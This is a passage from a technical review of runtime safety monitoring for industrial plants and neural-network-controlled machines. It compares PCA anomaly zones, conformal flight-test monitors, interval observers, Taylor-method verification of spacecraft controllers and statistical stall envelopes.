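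Too few samples make the components themselves unreliable. Suppose 42 signals contain nothing but independent noise, so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. For large data sets, a standard result in statistics puts the variances that PCA finds between

$$\Big(1-\sqrt{p/n}\Big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(1+\sqrt{p/n}\Big)^2,$$

where $p$ is the number of signals and $n$ the number of samples. With the acetone plant's 3,040 samples, the range is 0.78 to 1.25. With a tenth of them in each of ten zones, it widens to between 0.39 and 1.88. PCA then appears to find directions with nearly five times the variance of others, although there is no structure at all. Correlated samples make this worse because they contain less information.

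Even a well-fitted model becomes outdated. Hodge and colleagues call a change in the inputs a covariate shift if the right answer for each input stays the same. Their examples include sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and more fog than the designers expected. If the monitor's limits are fixed, slow drift of this kind causes false alarms, or pushes the readings toward one limit so that the monitor misses faults in the other direction.

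Continually updating the averages can help, but it can also make the monitor treat a slow fault as normal. Suppose the monitor moves its average 1% of the way towards each new reading, and a failing sensor drifts by 0.02 standard deviations per sample. The average then stays about 2 standard deviations behind the reading, so T² for that sensor stays near 4, below the limit of 6.63. After 1,000 samples, the reading has drifted 20 standard deviations from its original value without an alarm. An engineer can prevent this by keeping the original model as a second check and limiting how far the averages may move before a person reviews them.

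### Where plain PCA holds its own

Blakely's results on the real sodium loop favour classical detectors over neural ones. At the same severity level and false-alarm rate as before, the best classical detector flagged essentially all disturbed samples for seven of the nine disturbances. The best neural detector, either an autoencoder or a network that forecasts the next readings, never flagged more than 12%. These figures are for the best detector in each family, so they don't show that PCA alone did as well. Blakely spells out only one direct comparison, in which sensors were held at abnormal values. A random disturbed sample scored higher than a random normal one 100% of the time with PCA reconstruction error, 99% with T² and 97% with the autoencoder.

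The comparison may be unfair to the neural detectors, since Blakely chose their settings once and never tuned them. The tests also used periods from the training data. More importantly, 96% of the segments in the plant's record were steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse for plants that spend much of their time in transition, where normal behaviour is curved and depends on the mode. A drone that constantly changes manoeuvre is closer to that case than to a steady sodium loop.

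Choosing a detector by its scores on simulated data is also risky. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator are much better behaved than real process data. In preliminary tests on a real distillation plant, the same detection methods gave "only very poor results". Blakely describes a benchmark that tested thirty methods on the simulator and on two real pilot plants, and no method was consistently best.

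Plain PCA gives the same answer every time, which is a practical advantage. In Blakely's tests, T² and PCA reconstruction error had identical scores over five training runs, while the autoencoder's scores varied. Ren and colleagues trained their plain autoencoder 50 times, and its reconstruction error detected an average of 62% of samples with one cooling-water fault, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs. An engineer who certifies a trained autoencoder would have to repeat the tests after retraining it, even on the same data.

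Computing time is a weaker objection to kernel PCA. The method compares every new sample with all the training samples. Ren and colleagues consider this too slow for real systems, and they made their own version about 100 times faster. But comparing a new sample with 1,168 training samples of 33 variables takes about 39,000 subtractions, which is trivial for a plant that reports every three minutes. Speed matters more on a small flight computer or with millions of training samples.

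Before choosing a more complex detector, an engineer can plot the normal scores against each other, two components at a time. A ring, bend or gap shows that an ellipse is the wrong shape, and often suggests where to divide the data. If the plots look like simple ovals, a nonlinear detector may have little curvature to exploit, and computing SPE for separate groups of sensors or adding time lags would be a better use of time.

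## Does being inside a zone mean that the system is safe?

Being inside a zone does not mean that the system is safe. Even a monitor that detected every unusual state without error would miss dangers that occur in normal operation and raise alarms over harmless new states. To guard against danger, engineers need examples of dangerous states or a model of how the system behaves.

### Unusual and unsafe

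*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for image classifiers. In one example, a network labels 93.7% of test pictures correctly, and 80.4% when the pictures are brightened by a factor of 2. Suppose half the incoming pictures are originals and half are brightened, and a perfect detector rejects every brightened one. The detector would remove about three-quarters of the network's errors, but the network would have labeled four out of five rejected pictures correctly, and it would still mislabel 6.3% of the accepted ones.

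Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 combinations of networks and unusual images. They concluded that good scores at detecting unusual images can give a false impression of safety and don't show which monitor is best at catching errors. They also found that monitors improve if engineers first remove the training images that the network gets wrong. A PCA zone would probably also improve if engineers excluded from its examples of good operation any recordings in which the machine ran as usual but came close to an accident.

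In a robot, a wrong output doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because other parts may correct the mistake. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) therefore argues that engineers should judge how well the whole robot copes with unfamiliar conditions.

PCA also ranks directions by variance, so it can leave out a measurement that matters for safety. Suppose a drone has nine sensors that all follow its airspeed, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, and a tenth that measures vibration in one arm and is unrelated to the rest. The first component carries 82% of the variance, and many engineers would consider that enough to keep only this component. But it gives vibration no weight, so its score would be the same however much the arm shook. SPE does include vibration, and its 99% limit corresponds to roughly 2.5 standard deviations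 of it. But that limit depends only on how often the arm vibrates that much, and the arm might crack at 1.5 standard deviations or survive 10.

Feedback control can also make a damaged machine look normal. Suppose a drone hovers with its motors at 50% of full command, and ice on the propellers cuts their thrust by 40%. The controller raises the commands to 83%, and the drone's height and tilt return to their usual values. The monitor will accept 83% if the recordings include flights with heavy loads. But the drone can now increase its thrust by only 20% in an emergency, down from 100% before the ice. Adding the load's weight to the measurements would expose the problem.

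Dario and colleagues point out that some faults never appear in the network's input, so no check of the input can find them. Hodge and colleagues regard out-of-distribution detection as one part of a larger monitoring system, which should also check the flow of data, the model's response time and whether the original safety argument still holds.

### Learning from unsafe flights

Test pilots need to know when to abort aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly understand. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor for this purpose and tested it in simulation.

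Their simulated aircraft has three state variables: its sideslip angle (the sideways angle between its nose and its direction of travel), its roll rate and its yaw rate. In each run, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. The simulator draws the aircraft's unknown parameters at random from a chosen range. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to give at least 0.25 seconds' warning. It works in three stages:

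1. It takes the last three sets of measurements, 0.05 seconds apart. Each set contains the three state variables, the sideways acceleration and the positions of the rudder and ailerons, so there are 18 numbers in all. A linear formula fitted to safe runs predicts the six measurements 0.25 seconds later.
2. It compares the predicted state $y$ with predictions from earlier unsafe and safe runs, using the score

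$$s(y)=\min_{\text{unsafe}}\lVert y-y_u\rVert^2-\min_{\text{safe}}\lVert y-y_s\rVert^2 .$$

A low score means that $y$ is closer to an unsafe example than to a safe one. Each unsafe example comes from 0.25 seconds before a failure.

3. It converts the score to a conformal p-value, roughly the share of unsafe examples that looked no more dangerous than the present state. The monitor alerts the pilot when this value reaches the chosen miss rate $\epsilon$.

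A high p-value is therefore a warning, unlike on Burger's charts, where a low p-value is the warning because new samples are compared with normal ones. The calibration method comes from an earlier robotics paper, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). The method scores each unsafe example against the others, so engineers don't have to hold any back. In that paper, people only had to stop a robot's run when it became unsafe, and an alert could switch the robot to a backup mode.

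Feldman and colleagues trained the monitor on ten data sets with 50 unsafe runs each and tested it on 500 trajectories. They counted an unsafe run as a miss if the monitor gave no alert at least 0.25 seconds before the failure. The full monitor's miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. It also gave false alerts on fewer safe runs than versions that skipped the prediction, used the current acceleration as the score, or replaced the prediction with PCA.

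The PCA version reduced the 18 measurements to six scores and performed poorly. Feldman and colleagues explain that PCA is designed for "data reconstruction not prediction". They plot the results but don't give the rates as numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. Calibration limits the misses however good the scores are, so poorly chosen directions lead to more false alarms.

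Like PCA, the prediction formula is linear and turns 18 numbers into six, so the two versions differ only in which combinations they keep. Suppose the last three values of sideways acceleration are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 g. If the trend continues, the acceleration will reach 0.65 g a quarter of a second later. If the values are instead 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 g, it will fall to 0.05 g. Both sequences have the same average, so only the trend distinguishes the dangerous one from the harmless one. But successive readings are so similar that the trend has little variance. If readings 0.1 seconds apart have a correlation of 0.9, the trend accounts for about 3% of the variance of the three readings, and PCA is likely to drop it.

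The comparison is evidence against using PCA to condense measurements before a separate method detects danger. Partial least squares, which Laurí and colleagues used for prediction, might do better. The comparison doesn't test an ordinary PCA monitor, because the PCA version used neither T² nor SPE.

One alternative, which used the predicted sideways acceleration as the score, did no worse than the full monitor. This was possible only because the danger is a known limit on one measured quantity. An engineer who has such a limit should probably use it directly. Feldman and colleagues intend their general method for cases where safety depends on a slow structural calculation or a pilot's judgement, but they have not yet tested it on such cases.

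### Missed dangers and false alarms

A conformal limit calibrated on normal runs controls the rate of false alarms, while one calibrated on unsafe runs controls the rate of missed dangers. Neither guarantee is enough on its own, because a monitor could meet the first by never raising an alarm or the second by raising one in every run. To keep both rates low, engineers need data from both kinds of run and scores that differ enough for a threshold to separate the two.

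The alert threshold follows the same ranking rule as a conformal limit set on normal runs, so the number of unsafe runs limits how low a miss rate it can guarantee. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without raising an alarm on every run is about 2%. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, collecting those 50 takes about 50,000 simulations.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of unsafe runs that an engineer might have collected. In standard conformal calibration with 50 runs and a 10% limit, the true miss rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a particular monitor could easily miss 14% of dangers.

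The guarantee's most important condition is that future runs resemble the calibration runs. Feldman and colleagues treat the real aircraft's parameters as one more random draw from the range used in the simulator. The guarantee doesn't cover an aircraft outside that range, a pilot who flies a different manoeuvre, or a retrained controller that fails in new ways.

### Enclosing the true state

Engineers who have a reliable model of the machine can use an interval observer, a program that runs alongside the machine and computes a lower and an upper bound for every state variable, including those with no sensor. If the model is right, and noise and disturbances stay within assumed limits, the true state always lies between the bounds.

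Take a car whose speed changes every tenth of a second by 0.1 times the acceleration command, plus a disturbance of at most 0.05 metres per second. Its speedometer is accurate to 0.001 metres per second. The upper bound on its speed is

$$\overline v_{t+1}=(1-L)\,\overline v_t+0.1\,\overline u_t+L\,(y_t+0.001)+0.05 .$$

Here $y_t$ is the measured speed, $\overline u_t$ is the highest command the network could be giving, and the engineer chooses the gain $L$. The lower bound uses the lowest command and subtracts the errors instead of adding them. If the command is known exactly and $L$ is 0.5, an initial uncertainty of 2 metres per second falls to 1.1 after one step and settles at about 0.2. The gain must not exceed 1. Otherwise, raising the upper bound at one step would lower it at the next, and the bound could fall below the true speed.

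If the command is uncertain, the observer needs bounds on the network's output. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) computes them with two modified copies of the network. The copy for the upper bound multiplies each positive weight by the highest possible input and each negative weight by the lowest, and the copy for the lower bound does the reverse. For example, if a neuron computes $2a-b$ and both inputs are between 0 and 1, its output bounds are −1 and 2.

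These ranges always contain the true value but can be too wide, because the method treats the inputs as independent. For example, if a neuron subtracts one signal from an identical one, and both lie between 0 and 1, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1.

The method suits large networks when all their inputs are measured values. Both copies then receive the same inputs, so engineers can choose the gains without considering the network. By contrast, Xiang notes that some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours to verify offline.

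In *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to systems with disturbances and noisy measurements. They also calculate tighter bounds by treating each neuron as either on or off and searching for the combinations that give the highest and lowest outputs. They simulated a cruise control system with six state variables and a network with ten neurons in each hidden layer. The search took an average of 0.006 seconds per step, and the steps were 0.1 seconds apart.

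The tighter bounds detected a small oscillating fault in the acceleration command that the looser ones missed. In another test, the car received false position data from the car ahead, with errors of up to 5 metres, but the network's command changed so little that it stayed within both sets of bounds. The researchers detected the fault only by comparing the measured gap between the cars with the observer's predicted interval. A monitor that checks only a network's output can therefore miss a large sensor fault.

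If the whole interval lies inside the safe range, the state is safe. If not, Lan and colleagues call its safety undefined, because the state may be dangerous or the interval may just be too wide. Suppose the gap to the car ahead must be at least 38 metres. A state with an interval of 40 to 42 metres is safe, but the safety of one with an interval of 37 to 39 metres is undefined. If a cruise controller aimed for exactly 38 metres, its safety would nearly always be undefined, so engineers need some distance between the target and the safety bound.

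The guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions are true. A steep hill could create a disturbance larger than the assumed limit, and the true speed could then leave the interval even if every calculation was correct. Lan and colleagues assume measurement errors of at most 0.001 metres or metres per second, which seems optimistic for a car's sensors. Both studies are simulations whose equations the researchers knew.

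### Bounding the outcome in each part of the state space

An interval observer follows the machine as it runs. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, calculate in advance where a neural controller will take a spacecraft from a whole region of starting points. The usual approach is to simulate a random sample of starts. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) warns that this leaves every start between the samples untested, although neural networks can fail on isolated inputs. The alternative, which uses automatic domain splitting, works as follows:

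1. Insert the network into the equations of motion. The starting state then determines the whole trajectory.
2. Approximate the outcome, such as the closest approach to a target, by a Taylor polynomial in the starting state.
3. Estimate the polynomial's largest error over the region. If it is too large, cut the region in half along the variable that contributes most to the error, and repeat for each half.
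4. Bound the polynomial on every part, add the estimated error, and compare the result with the mission's limit.

Halving a region in step 3 reduces the error bound of a fourth-order polynomial by a factor of $2^5=32$.

For step 4, the method scales each variable to run from −1 to 1, so that no term can exceed the size of its coefficient. If the outcome is $0.4+0.3x-0.2x^2$, the upper bound is $0.4+0.3+0.2=0.9$. The true maximum is 0.51, so with a limit of 0.8 the method would wrongly mark this region as unsafe. Cutting the region through the middle gives upper bounds of 0.5 and 0.6 for the two halves, so both pass.

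In their first test, Evans and Armellin examined a network that steers a spacecraft to meet another. The starting position could vary by 55 metres either way in one direction and 150 metres either way in the other. The result was acceptable if the spacecraft came close enough to the target at a low enough relative speed, judged on a combined scale based on 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second. The method divided the region of starting positions into 35 parts. Five failed, all at one edge, and the other 30 covered 92.2% of the region.

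In the second test, a network guided a spacecraft from Earth to Mars. The researchers simulated 10,000 optimal trajectories, and the highest speed relative to Mars at the edge of its sphere of influence was 296 metres per second. They set the limit 10% above that. The method produced 478 parts, and the planned starting point was right beside parts that failed. Evans and Armellin reasonably suggest that the controller may be inadequate, but a failed part can contain safe starts, so the result doesn't prove that a tiny deviation would break the limit.

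These parts come close to being operating zones with safety bounds. Before departure, an operator could look up the spacecraft's position and see whether the outcome is acceptable. The cuts depend on where the polynomial becomes inaccurate, not on how often the spacecraft is in each part.

The method requires known dynamics and a smooth network. Evans and Armellin use neurons based on sine functions because the common ReLU neuron has a kink where Taylor's method does not work. They also vary only the starting position, which makes up two of the four state variables in the first test and three of the seven in the second. A fourth-order polynomial has 15 terms with two variables but 163,185 with the acetone plant's 42 signals, so the method seems unlikely to handle a plant of that size directly.

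The bounds are also not fully proved. Evans and Armellin estimate the polynomial's error by fitting a curve to the sizes of the calculated terms and extrapolating it to the next order. Engineers would need a proved limit on this error before treating the result as the validated safety certificate that ESA describes as the goal.

### Envelopes that rely on statistics

In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues treat whether a reading is familiar and what it means as separate questions. Their example is stall, in which a wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Sensors on a test wing in a wind tunnel recorded how strongly it vibrated at different airspeeds and angles. The researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the readings from each flight state $\theta$, a combination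 of airspeed and angle.

A reading $x$ is familiar if its Mahalanobis distance from at least one flight state is below a threshold $z$. The probability of stall is

$$P(\text{stall}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{\theta\ \text{in stall}}p_\theta(x)}{\sum_{\text{all }\theta}p_\theta(x)},$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the density of that reading in state $\theta$. The monitor reports stall or no stall only if the reading is familiar and the probability of that answer reaches a second threshold, $\tau$. Otherwise, the reading falls outside the safety envelope. A reading can therefore be perfectly familiar and still be a clear sign of stall, which a T² chart fitted to all the recordings would accept as normal.

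| Known airspeed | Readings inside the envelope | Readings classified wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 m/s | 93.8% | 0.9% |
| None | 73.6% | 3.3% |

Knowing the airspeed helps because a vibration signal with an energy of 1 probably indicates stall at 6 metres per second but normal flight at 20. This is a good reason to give each operating zone its own safety bound. Adding a second sensor also helped, reducing the share of wrong classifications to 1.0% when the airspeed was unknown.

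Cruz-Camacho and colleagues calculated these percentages from the fitted distributions, not from new measurements, so the percentages would be wrong if the distributions were wrong. They also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that the definitions fit together as intended and to generate monitoring code. The proofs have the same limitation, because they do not show that a real wing's vibrations are Gaussian.

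The model also treats every flight state as equally likely. Suppose half the states in the model are stalls, and a reading gives a 90% probability of stall. If the wing actually stalls only 1% of the time, the correct probability for the same reading is about 8%. A threshold of 90% would then produce mostly false stall warnings.

### Combining a PCA zone with a bound

Cruz-Camacho and colleagues suggest using their envelope inside a Simplex architecture, either within the existing safety region or in place of it. None of these studies combines a PCA zone with a bound calculated from a model, so what follows is inference. The simplest combination would run both checks at once. The PCA check would test for signs that the machine no longer behaves as it did when engineers built the model, and the bound would show whether the outcome is safe if the model still applies.

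| PCA check | Bound from the model | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Safe | Let the learned controller continue |
| Alarm | Safe | Slow down and check the model's assumptions |
| Normal | Not shown to be safe | Restrict the controller's commands |
| Alarm | Not shown to be safe | Switch to the fallback controller |

In the second row, the calculation might be correct for the machine as it was before something changed, such as a part breaking. The third row covers familiar dangers, which PCA alone would accept. For the iced drone, both checks could pass if neither takes the load into account, so using two monitors doesn't remove the need to measure the relevant variables.

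PCA might also make the calculation smaller. Engineers could split the space of retained scores instead of the space of all sensors and bound the outcome in each part. Real states do not lie exactly in the retained subspace, so every bound would need an extra margin of

$$K\sqrt{\mathrm{SPE}_{\lim}},$$

where $K$ is the most that the outcome can change per unit of distance from the subspace. For the acetone plant, with an SPE limit of 5.07, the margin is about $2.25K$. The plant would still have 23 scores, and cutting each of their ranges in half once would create 8.4 million parts, so the approach looks more practical for machines that need only two or three components. Finding $K$ could also be difficult, because it describes what happens in the directions that PCA discards, where normal recordings contain the least movement to learn from.
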